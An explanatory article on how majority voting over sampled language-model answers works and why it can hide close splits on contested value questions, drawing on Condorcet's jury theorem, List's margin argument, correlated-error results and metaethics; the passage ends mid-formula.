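# Majority voting over AI model answers on contested value questions

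## How a majority vote over model answers works

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question. Developers make use of this by taking a majority vote, which means collecting several answers and keeping the most common one. The answers may come from asking one model repeatedly or from asking several different models (a panel) once each. The person who asked usually receives only the winning answer.

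Researchers developed majority voting on problems with one right answer, such as school arithmetic. But people also ask models contested value questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. These are questions about what is right, good or preferable, on which informed people disagree and which no agreed test can settle. A vote still produces a winner, but if the count was close, that answer may have won by chance, and the reader can't tell from the reply that the answers were divided.

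### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. Since each token affects the probabilities of those after it, one early draw can change the reply's conclusion. An answer generated this way is called a sample.

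A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines had an open model write about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All thousand matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The engineers traced the difference to server load, meaning how many other requests the machine is handling. The load affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because it rounds as it adds, a different order slightly changes the total. When the engineers rewrote the software to keep the order constant, all thousand texts were identical.

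Users cannot always reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an error message stating that only the default value of 1 is allowed.

### From many samples to one answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, described the standard method for voting with a single model. They prompted a model to reason in writing before answering, drew up to 40 samples per question, and took the most common final answer. This is the answer a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the final answer in sample i and 1(·) equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Only final answers are counted, so two samples that reach the same answer through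 unrelated reasoning count as two votes for it.

In one example, the task is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM model answered 40 when it took the most likely token at every step. Sampled lines of reasoning used different subtractions to reach the correct answer, 25, so voting corrected the error. The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more than mistaken ones do. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

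Extracting the final answer is easy in arithmetic, where a program can read off the first number after the words "The answer is". Wang and colleagues noted that majority voting works only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, so somebody who wants to vote on a moral question must first impose one, such as "wrong" and "not wrong". Imposing a set can change the verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. With a fixed menu of verdicts, 38.2% of the models' judgments blamed the narrator alone. When the models received only the dilemma and replied as they would to any user, the figure was 9.2%, and about a fifth of replies to the unaltered dilemmas gave no verdict. Some of that gap may come from sorting free text into categories,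 since two human annotators sorting the same replies agreed only 66% of the time. Even so, a fixed menu can produce a vote where the model would otherwise have taken no side.

With two options, the winner needs more than half the votes. With more than two, the usual rule returns the plurality answer, the one with the most votes, which may have less than half of them (*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026). Some samples contain no answer that the program can read. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) dropped those before the vote and broke ties alphabetically. Such choices have little effect on results across a whole benchmark, although the tie-break decides the answer to any question that ties. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, replacing a fixed tie-break with a random one changed the main measure by at most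 0.009.

The program then returns the winner and discards the vote counts, although it could keep them without drawing more samples. Wang and colleagues found that the winner's share of the votes tracked accuracy closely on GSM8K, and suggested treating a low share as a sign that the model is unsure. The medical study *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) keeps the counts. It draws up to 20 samples per question, takes the majority answer, and computes a confidence score from the spread of the votes.

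### Votes among judges and votes in training

Developers also use votes in two places that users never see. One is evaluation, where models judge other models' output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes panels of different models voting on each item. The appeal of this approach goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Panels handle split votes differently. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a panel of three returns the majority verdict, and a 2 to 1 split is treated as medium confidence. In *SLMJury* (2026), three judges mark an answer correct or incorrect, and the result is "Undefined" if neither verdict gets two votes. Both schemes record some of the disagreement, which ordinary self-consistency does not.

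Majority voting is also used in training, to choose a single label for an example that several people have labelled differently. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) calls this the standard practice and objects that it treats disagreement as noise, silencing minority views on matters such as whether a comment is toxic. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) reports that early work on subjective texts used majority vote to reduce annotators' disagreement to one training signal. The votes can also come from models. Wang and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a model on its own voted answers so that it would give the better answer in one try. While a vote over answers affects one reply, a vote over training labels shapes every later reply, and those replies may show no sign of the disagreement because the model has learned only the winning side.

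### An invented example: eight to seven

In a made-up example, a user asks a model whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages when you suspect an affair, and the system samples fifteen answers. In eight, the model concludes that it is wrong, mostly because it breaches the partner's privacy and a direct conversation is still possible. In the other seven, it concludes that it is not wrong, because the suspected deception is the more serious breach and the suspicious partner has a lot at stake, perhaps including their health.

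The user sees an answer such as "Yes, it is wrong to read your partner's messages, even if you suspect an affair", followed by the reasons from one of the eight samples that answered yes. The user doesn't see that the vote was 53% to 47%, or that the margin (the winner's votes minus the runner-up's) was one. The user also doesn't see the case for the other side, which may matter more to someone deciding what to do tonight.

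How solid is the verdict? Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, gives the formula for the chance that a majority of repeated calls goes one way, when the calls are independent and each goes that way with probability q. For fifteen calls it adds up the chances of getting 8, 9 and so on up to 15:

P = Σ (from k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹⁵⁻ᵏ

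Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k calls out of fifteen. Liu writes the formula for correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same for any two-way choice. If the model's underlying chance of answering "wrong" is exactly 8 in 15, P is about 0.60, so a second fifteen-sample vote would have a 40% chance of giving the opposite verdict. But 8 in 15 is only an estimate from a count of 8 to 7, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying chance runs from about 30% to about 75%.

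How the program reads answers and breaks ties can also decide the result. If it fails to read one of the eight majority samples, the vote is tied at seven each, and an alphabetical tie-break picks "not wrong" over "wrong".

### Four causes of a near-even split

A count of 8 to 7 can have different causes. One is that the question is factual and hard for the model. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked a model ten times about the sequence of energy transformations when someone switches on a battery-powered flashlight. Five answers correctly started from chemical energy and five started from electrical energy. The model did not reliably identify a battery's stored energy as chemical. Taking more votes does not always help, because when the model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely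 to win. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Bahuguna found that voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for one small model and 66% for another, even though average accuracy rose slightly.

Samples may also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Nan and colleagues also asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples named Robert Borden, who served until July of that year, and others named Arthur Meighen, who then succeeded him. Both answers are historically correct under different readings of "in 1920". Asking the user what they meant would resolve the ambiguity.

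People can't settle a contested value question, such as the case of the partner's messages, by looking up a fact, and they would still disagree about it even if the wording were perfectly clear.

Last, a close count can be mostly random noise. A model that answers "wrong" 70% of the time leans clearly toward that answer, but 15 samples from it will still split 8 to 7, in one direction or the other, about 12% of the time. Drawing more samples would reveal the lean.

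The count alone cannot separate these cases. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) make a related point about human voters, that answers to "A or B?" questions cannot distinguish structured disagreement in a population from noise. Reading the samples can help. Nan and colleagues had a second model study the ten answers and attribute the split to an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. When they reworded the question to check the diagnosis, uncertainty fell sharply where the diagnosis was ambiguity and hardly moved where it was missing knowledge. Neither their scheme nor the older division of uncertainty into randomness in the data and limits of the model has a category for disagreement about values. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the older division too crude for language models on other grounds. Real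 questions also mix the causes. The partner's messages raise a question of fact (how strong is the evidence of an affair?) and an ambiguity (do the two already share their passwords?) as well as the ethical question.

### Three separate problems

Even when the question is clearly about values, a majority vote can mislead in three ways, and fixing one may not fix another.

The winner in the 8 to 7 case is unstable, but drawing more samples makes it more stable. If the model's chance of giving the likelier answer stays at 8 in 15, the probability that a second vote goes against that answer falls from 40% with 15 samples to about 25% with 101 and under 2% with 1,001. Liu shows that the majority becomes completely stable as the number of samples grows without limit, unless the chance is exactly one half, in which case the result stays a coin toss.

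Taking many samples produces a stable winner but hides a large minority. With 1,001 samples, the user gets the same verdict nearly every time, even though about 47% of the answers disagree with it. The user reliably learns which side is ahead, but not by how much. Only reporting the split, or the losing side's arguments, would help.

Reporting the split doesn't help, however, when the model's samples agree but people don't. All fifteen samples might be that reading the messages is wrong, while fifteen people would divide almost evenly. Reporting 15 to 0 would then make the matter look settled. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, which compared the advice of 25 models with people's choices in everyday dilemmas. Taking more samples wouldn't solve the problem, because samples measure how much the model's answers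 vary, not how much people disagree.

If near-even votes fall mostly on value questions, a close count could help flag them, but the evidence is mixed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found models less consistent on euthanasia than on Thanksgiving, though they varied the wording, format and language of the questions rather than sampling one prompt repeatedly. Votes also split on factual questions. They split often enough on arithmetic for voting to raise PaLM's score by 18 points, and the flashlight question, an elementary science question, split five to five. None of these studies compared the number of near-even votes on factual and value questions.

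## What jury theorems prove about a split vote

The usual argument for trusting a majority comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, published in 1785. Condorcet was writing about juries and assemblies, but the reasoning applies to any set of votes on a question with a correct answer, including fifteen samples from a language model. The theorem describes how likely a voting body is to reach the right answer, before anyone has voted. A user whose answer won by 8 to 7 needs to know how likely that particular majority is to be right. Condorcet also had a formula for this, and its results are much less reassuring for close votes.

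### Condorcet's theorem

*Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on voters who influence one another, lists the assumptions of the original theorem. Every voter must choose between exactly two options, one of which is correct. All voters have the same probability p of choosing correctly, called their competence, and p is above one half. The voters are independent, meaning that if you already know which option is correct, learning how one of them voted doesn't help you predict how another did.

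Under these assumptions the votes behave like tosses of a coin with a bias towards the truth. The chance that the majority is correct is the earlier sum for fifteen samples, extended to any odd number n of voters:

P(majority correct) = Σ (from k = (n + 1)/2 to n) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

According to the theorem, this chance rises toward 1 as n grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 79% in a group of fifteen and 98% in a group of 101. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would err about once in eight billion decisions. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, since real electorates are plainly not infallible.

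By the same calculation, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is worse than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 15 is right 21% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right only 2% of the time.

Equal competence matters too. If one voter who is right 90% of the time is joined by two who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. This problem affects a panel of different models but not repeated samples from one model, because those samples all have the same chance of being right on a given question.

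### What one particular count is worth

The philosopher Christian List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, pointed out that the jury theorem takes the truth as given and calculates the probability that the majority will be correct. A court or a chatbot's user instead knows what the majority chose and needs the probability that it is correct.

Bayes' theorem turns one into the other. Suppose h voters chose the winning answer and k chose the other, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the winner is correct, the chance of exactly this count is C(n, h) pʰ (1 − p)ᵏ. If the winner is wrong, the chance is C(n, h) (1 − p)ʰ pᵏ. With even prior odds, the probability that the winner is correct is the first expression divided by the sum of the two. The factor C(n, h) cancels, and so does pᵏ (1 − p)ᵏ. Writing m for the margin h − k leaves Condorcet's formula:

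P(winner correct, given the count) = pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

Each vote for the losing answer cancels one vote for the winner, so only the margin matters. In an 8 to 7 vote the margin is 1, and the formula reduces to p, the probability that a single vote is correct. The fifteen samples therefore provide only as much evidence as one, because the other fourteen cancel out.

A majority can be much less reliable after a narrow split than it is on average. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of fifteen is right 99.6% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time when the count is 8 to 7. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a similar example with fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but 84.5% of the time when the split is 8 to 6. A user who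 trusts the majority less after seeing a narrow split may therefore be reasoning well, but can only make that adjustment if the vote count is shown along with the winner.

List's best-known comparison is between a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0 for conviction and a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. By Condorcet's formula, the second verdict is more likely to be right because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12, even though nearly half of that jury disagreed. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the first verdict has a 99.2% chance of being right and the second a 99.7% chance.

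List also dropped the even prior odds. If the winning answer had probability r before the vote, the formula becomes

r pᵐ / (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ)

If a court starts from a one-in-a-thousand chance of guilt and each juror is right 60% of the time, guilty votes must outnumber not-guilty votes by at least 29 for the court to be 99% sure of guilt. A unanimous jury of 29 meets that requirement, and so does a 315 to 285 vote in a jury of 600. List concluded that, under these assumptions, rules requiring a fixed share of the votes, such as ten jurors out of twelve, are hard to defend as a way of finding the truth, and a fixed lead makes more sense.

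He did allow for other reasons to require a certain share of the vote, such as protecting minorities or making a decision more legitimate. He thought these reasons might be perfectly good where it is unclear that there is any truth to find, which may well be the case for a contested value question. A reader who sees only the majority answer misses 49% of the answers in the 507 to 493 vote and none in the 12 to 0 vote, regardless of the margins.

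### Unknown and lopsided competence

List expected readers to guess that 12 to 0 was a stronger verdict than 507 to 493. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, argued that the guess has some merit. Condorcet's formula treats p as known. But if jurors were right 60% of the time, a jury of 1,000 would produce about 600 correct votes and almost never as few as 507. A 507 to 493 split is therefore reason to suspect that the jurors are barely better than chance on this question, in which case a lead of fourteen votes is weak evidence that the majority is right.

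Their own example compares 10 to 0 with 56 to 44. A unanimous vote of ten fits a competence of about 0.79 or more, while 56 to 44 fits nothing above about 0.61, if one allows two standard deviations either way. No single competence comfortably explains both. So Romeijn and Atkinson let the count inform the estimate of competence. They start by treating every value between one half and 1 as equally likely, separately for each of the two possible truths, and then update on the votes. With n₁ votes for the winner, n₀ against and n in total, the probability that the winner is correct becomes

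(n + 1)! / (n₁! n₀!) × ∫ (from ½ to 1) rⁿ¹ (1 − r)ⁿ⁰ dr

where the exponents are n₁ and n₀, and r runs over the possible chances of a vote for the winner. The table sets the results beside Condorcet's formula with p fixed at 0.6.

| Count | Margin | Winner correct if p is known to be 0.6 | Winner correct if p is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 8 to 7 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 to 0 | 10 | 98.3% | 99.95% |
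| 12 to 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 99.99% |
| 56 to 44 | 12 | 99.2% | 88% |
| 507 to 493 | 14 | 99.7% | 67% |

When jurors' competence is unknown, a verdict reached by 8 votes to 7 is less likely to be correct than a single juror's vote. A single vote has a 75% chance of being correct, because the average competence between one half and 1 is 0.75. A split as close as 8 to 7 suggests that the question is hard for these jurors, which lowers the chance to 60%. As the jury grows, the chance that the verdict is correct falls towards 50% if the lead in votes stays fixed, but rises towards 100% if the winner's share stays fixed above one half.

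This is closer to the position of someone voting over model samples. A developer may know that a model gets 80% of a benchmark right, but that is an average, and the model's competence on a particular question could be almost anything. It could even be below one half, which Romeijn and Atkinson's starting assumption rules out.

List found another case in which the proportion of votes matters. Condorcet's formula assumes that jurors are as good at recognising guilt as innocence. If each juror instead votes "guilty" 80% of the time when the defendant is guilty and 40% of the time when the defendant is innocent, the juror is still right more than half the time in both cases (80% and 60%). A guilty defendant should then draw about twelve "guilty" votes from fifteen jurors, and an innocent one about six. Eight is closer to six, so an 8 to 7 vote for "guilty" is good evidence of innocence. With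 even prior odds, it leaves only about a 10% chance of guilt.

With jurors of this kind, a given lead for "guilty" becomes weaker evidence of guilt as the jury grows, whereas it becomes stronger evidence with jurors who are better at recognising innocence. A model that tends to condemn regardless of the facts would vote like the jurors in the example, and a majority rule cannot correct for this tendency.

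### How often the winner changes

These formulas all assume the question has a correct answer, but the chance that a second vote would go the other way can be estimated without that assumption, as the case of the partner's messages showed.

Suppose a model is even more closely split than in that case, answering A with probability 0.52 and B with 0.48. Putting 0.52 into Condorcet's sum gives the chance that A wins.

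| Samples per vote | A wins | Two separate votes give opposite winners | Average share of samples for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56% | 49% | 48% |
| 101 | 66% | 45% | 48% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 18% | 48% |

With fifteen samples, two people who ask the same question are about as likely to get opposite verdicts as matching ones, and 101 samples barely improve this. A thousand samples make the winner fairly stable, but the values in the last column don't change.

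How many samples would be enough? *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a general bound. Let γ be the gap between the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and let |𝒜| be the number of different answers that the model might give. Then a plurality vote over K independent samples returns the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (|𝒜| − 1) e^(−Kγ²/2)

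For a two-way question with a 70 to 30 lean, 38 samples guarantee 95% stability, while a 52 to 48 lean requires 3,745. These figures come from a cautious bound, and an exact binomial calculation gives about 1,700 for the closer split. By either method, halving the gap between the two answers roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, so the close votes that most need stabilising also require the most samples.

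### Errors with a common cause

Voters can violate Condorcet's independence assumption even if they never talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from communicating. Their votes are still correlated because they read the same published figures and rely on the same theories. If banks look healthier on paper than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake. Even weather that gives everyone a headache would correlate their votes.

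One way to restore independence is to hold the common causes of the votes fixed. Once we fix the evidence, theories and weather that economists share, any remaining differences between their votes are individual, so the votes are independent again. But competence then requires each economist to be more likely right than wrong in those particular circumstances, and some circumstances are misleading. Economists may be right about most recessions but more often wrong than right about the one in 2008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, since independence is plausible only if we hold many facts fixed, and competence is then no longer plausible.

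Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. Half of the problems are easy, and each voter gets them right 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter gets them right 49% of the time. A single voter is therefore right 74% of the time overall. A majority of 1,001 voters almost always gets the easy problems right but gets only 26% of the difficult ones right, so its overall accuracy is 63%. As the group grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%.

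Their replacement theorem has weaker assumptions and a weaker conclusion. It assumes that votes are independent given the problem and all its common causes. It also assumes that voters face easy problems at least as often as correspondingly difficult ones, so that a competence of 0.6 is at least as common as 0.4, 0.7 at least as common as 0.3, and so on. (The 0.99 and 0.49 example violates this assumption because competence is sometimes 0.49 but never 0.51.) Under these assumptions, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but as groups grow, their accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters are exactly at chance. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest difficult, accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many people vote.

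Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, reach a similar limit with a different model. Each voter's judgment mixes a component that all voters share with one of its own, and ρ is the resulting correlation between voters' underlying judgments. With an infinite number of voters, the majority still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

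where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Voting averages away each voter's own component and leaves the shared one untouched. If voters are right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, roughly what Li and Hai measured between open models from different families, an infinite panel is still wrong 14% of the time. One voter alone is wrong 20% of the time.

Survey statisticians have a simpler way to express the loss. People in one household resemble each other, so interviewing all of them adds less information than interviewing strangers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the standard correction to model answers. If ρ now stands for the correlation between the correctness of any two votes, then n votes carry as much information about accuracy as

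n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of votes, and it can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth fewer than ten independent ones. The nine-model panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had, as the title suggests, an effective size of about two.

### Why repeated samples converge on the most common answer

Repeatedly sampling one model holds nearly every common cause of its answers fixed, including the weights, prompt and training data, so only the random draws differ. For a given question and fixed settings, the samples are independent, as Sasahara and colleagues note. Condorcet's independence assumption, which is doubtful for human voters, therefore holds almost exactly. Whether the majority is likely to be right then depends on the model's competence on that particular question.

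By the law of large numbers, each answer's vote share approaches the model's probability of giving that answer as samples accumulate, so the most likely answer wins, whether or not it is correct. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof that the correct answer's chance of winning approaches 1 if it is more likely than its rival and 0 if it is less likely.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with a probability below one half, such as 40% against wrong answers at 35% and 25%, but it must still be the most common answer. The accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. Dietrich and Spiekermann's limit for human juries, the share of easy problems, is the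 same idea.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested the prediction on 13 open models with up to 30 samples per question. Going from 2 samples to 30 raised the accuracy of the plurality answer by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The correct answer was often among the samples even when voting did not select it. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, a single sample was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54% of the time. The researchers also predicted the vote using only their estimates of each model's answer probabilities, and were off by about half a percentage point on average.

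Their prompts asked for the answer before any reasoning, which probably explains why the gains were much smaller than those of Wang and colleagues, whose models reasoned first. Two of the 13 models reason first regardless of the prompt, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting. Reasoning first seems to leave more questions on which the model is often wrong but still gives the correct answer more often than any other, and those are the questions that voting can fix. Raising one model's temperature did not improve the plurality answer, because although it turned up more correct answers, it mostly added wrong ones.

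Under Condorcet's formula, a wide margin is evidence that the majority is right only if p, the chance that a single sample is right, is above one half. At p = 0.4, a unanimous vote of fifteen has about a 0.2% chance of being right. Such a vote would be rare at that p, but at p = 0.05 nearly half of all fifteen-sample votes would be unanimous and wrong. An observer who sees only the votes can't distinguish these from unanimous votes that are right. When Bahuguna tested two small models on graduate-level science, higher agreement among samples did not mean higher accuracy for the weaker model.

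If a value question has a correct answer at all, the samples lean towards it only if training made the model lean that way. Otherwise, adding samples only makes the vote a more precise measure of which answer this model gives most often.

### How often a reader would see a split

The theorems discussed so far judge the winner. Sasahara and colleagues asked what someone would see if the system showed all the votes, and they kept Condorcet's favourable assumptions of independent and equally competent advisers. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers stand on each side, since a lone dissenter may just be one adviser's slip. With K advisers, competence p and q = 1 − p, the chance of a visible split is

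P(visible split) = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The first subtraction removes the cases where at most one adviser is right, and the second removes those where at most one is wrong. For any p below 1, the probability of a split approaches 1 as K grows. Adding advisers makes the majority more reliable and disagreement more common. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split in 61% of cases.

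A correct majority is always likelier than a visible split if advisers' competence, p, is at least 0.8, but splits eventually become likelier if p is lower. The threshold is exactly 0.8 because, in large panels, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by about p and the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(pq), and these factors are equal at p = 0.8. A system that shows its votes will first display disagreement at least as often as its majority is right with 6 advisers at p = 0.6, 14 at p = 0.7 and 32 at p = 0.75. These sizes are no reason to stop adding advisers, since a split panel can have a correct majority and usually does.

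This affects how a reader should interpret an 8 to 7 count. On a factual question, even good advisers produce some dissent, and a system that displays it without explaining this may make a sound answer look doubtful. The size of the minority matters more than its existence, because in a large panel the dissenting share settles near q. A 47% minority therefore points to advisers who are either right or wrong about 53% of the time. The split cannot show which, since swapping p and q leaves the formula unchanged.

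Real panels will often split less than this, for reasons that don't make them more reliable. In simulations with 14 advisers at p = 0.7, Sasahara and colleagues found that a correlation of 0.5 in the advisers' underlying judgments cut visible splits from 95% of questions to 63%. It also raised the chance that all 14 would be wrong from about one in 20 million to about one in 66. The user would see more agreement but have less reason to trust it. Average competence can also mislead. If p is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, the average is still 0.7, but with 14 advisers a correct majority is again more likely than a split.

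The model assumes that every question has a correct answer. Sasahara and colleagues give the fairness of a policy as an example of a question that usually doesn't fit this assumption, and they warn that a system answering millions of queries could hide legitimate disagreement by treating a contested issue as settled. The 4/5 threshold doesn't apply to such a question, because there is no correct majority to compare with. The formula for a visible split still works, since it needs only the probability of each answer. For the model that answers A 52% of the time, 99.9% of fifteen-sample votes would have at least two samples on each side.

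## Whether questions of value have a correct answer to vote towards

Every jury theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theorems' controversial premise. The answer must not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or which rule combines their votes.

If a question of value has no correct answer, the arithmetic of majority voting still works, but it no longer measures reliability. In *Five to Four*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2014) illustrates this with an urn in which 60% of the balls are black. The chance that most of three balls drawn from it will be black equals the chance that a majority of three voters will be right if each is right 60% of the time. The same arithmetic would also give the chance that most of three opinions are long-winded or printed in pink, if 60% of opinions were.

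Suppose a model answers a contested value question a very large number of times, giving answer A in 52% of samples and answer B in 48%. The meaning of that split depends on what values are, and philosophers disagree about this.

### If there is a correct answer and voters tend to find it

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the question of whether euthanasia should be legal may have a correct answer, and a jury theorem applies to any voters who are more likely than not to find it.

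Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, infer voters' competence from the vote count. If a large vote splits 52 to 48 in favor of option A, voters are right either about 52% of the time or about 48% of the time, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. A is almost certainly correct in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second, so nobody should be more confident in A than they are that voters are right about 52% of the time.

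This makes the size of the majority matter in a way it doesn't in Condorcet's theorem, where a 51% majority in a huge electorate is practically as conclusive as a 70% one. After a 70 to 30 vote, a charitable observer can reasonably doubt that voters are wrong 70% of the time. After a vote of 50.1 to 49.9, Goodin and Estlund expect even that observer to find it quite believable that voters are wrong 50.1% of the time.

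Value questions make the choice harder because they have no answer key. A developer can measure how often a model gets arithmetic right, but not how often it is right about euthanasia. Waldron describes a similar difficulty with the US Supreme Court, which decides many important cases by five votes to four. Opponents of an abortion ruling tend to believe that the justices who voted for it are nearly always wrong about abortion. Condorcet's theorem gives these opponents no reason to trust the majority, because it assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they don't believe that about these justices.

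For a realist who trusts the model, a 52 to 48 vote is weak support for A, and the minority answers are mistakes. Discarding them still loses information, because a reader who sees only "A" can't tell this vote from a 70 to 30 one. Waldron doubts that expertise gives any reason to side with five experts against four, although he allows that siding with narrow majorities might give better results over many cases.

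### If a shared bias tilts the votes

Even if there is a correct answer, something all the voters share may push them away from it. For samples from one model, that could be any slant in the model's training.

Goodin and Estlund argue that a very large majority can be a warning sign. In 1964 the US Senate voted 88 to 2, or 98% in favour, for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam. It is hard to believe that politicians are either right or wrong 98% of the time on any subject, so Goodin and Estlund think it more likely that the senators all relied on one biased source, President Johnson's fabrications. They also imagine an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black voting 90 to 10 on a racially charged question, where the result may reflect the voters' race rather than the correct answer.

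A 52 to 48 majority is also fragile because a small bias is enough to produce it. If a model would otherwise have answered B 53% of the time, a bias of five percentage points towards A gives A its 52% majority. If B is the correct answer, majority voting then discards it. Reporting the split would at least show readers the support for B, but it wouldn't reveal the bias. A bias of twenty points would produce a 67 to 33 split, which a reader would take for a clear lean towards A.

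### If there is nothing to be right about

Expressivists think that a moral statement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. On this view, a 52 to 48 split between A and B shows only how often the model gives each answer. The B answers are not mistakes, and A is no more correct than B. Showing only A hides nearly half of the model's answers and makes a slight tendency look like a settled view.

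Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or culture. This leaves some room for jury theorems because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the correct answer could be something a society has constructed, such as a shared norm, provided the norm existed before the vote. For example, samples can be right or wrong about whether a particular society's norms forbid reading a partner's messages. A 52 to 48 split might then reflect uncertainty in the model's answers about those norms, or it might mean that different samples apply different societies' norms. In the second case both answers may be correct, and a reader needs to know which society each one applies to.

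The encyclopedia entry suggests that in politics an ambiguous question is often a bigger problem than the lack of a correct answer. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and these two questions have different correct answers. Voters can be competent about the factual part of a value question, such as how well safeguards would protect vulnerable patients if euthanasia were legal, even if the rest of the question has no correct answer.

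### If voters answer for themselves

The philosopher Hawthorne argues that the purpose of a ballot is, at least sometimes, to identify the policy that best promotes the public good. But people also vote for what is good for them. *What Should the Voter Know* discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's version of this idea, in which voters ask which of two candidates would bring about the outcome they personally rank higher. Voters can get this wrong, so they can be more or less competent, but the correct vote differs from person to person. On the view that moral truth is subjective, people can likewise be wrong about a moral question even though its correct answer differs from person to person.

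The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems for voters who may each have a different correct option, conjectured by Nicholas Miller in 1986 and by Christian List and Kai Spiekermann in 2016. In these theorems, an option is collectively correct if it is correct for most individuals. Under assumptions much like Condorcet's, a majority vote selects that option more reliably as the group grows.

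Simple arithmetic shows why. If A is better for a share s of the people, and each person judges their own case correctly with probability p, the expected share of votes for A is

sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)

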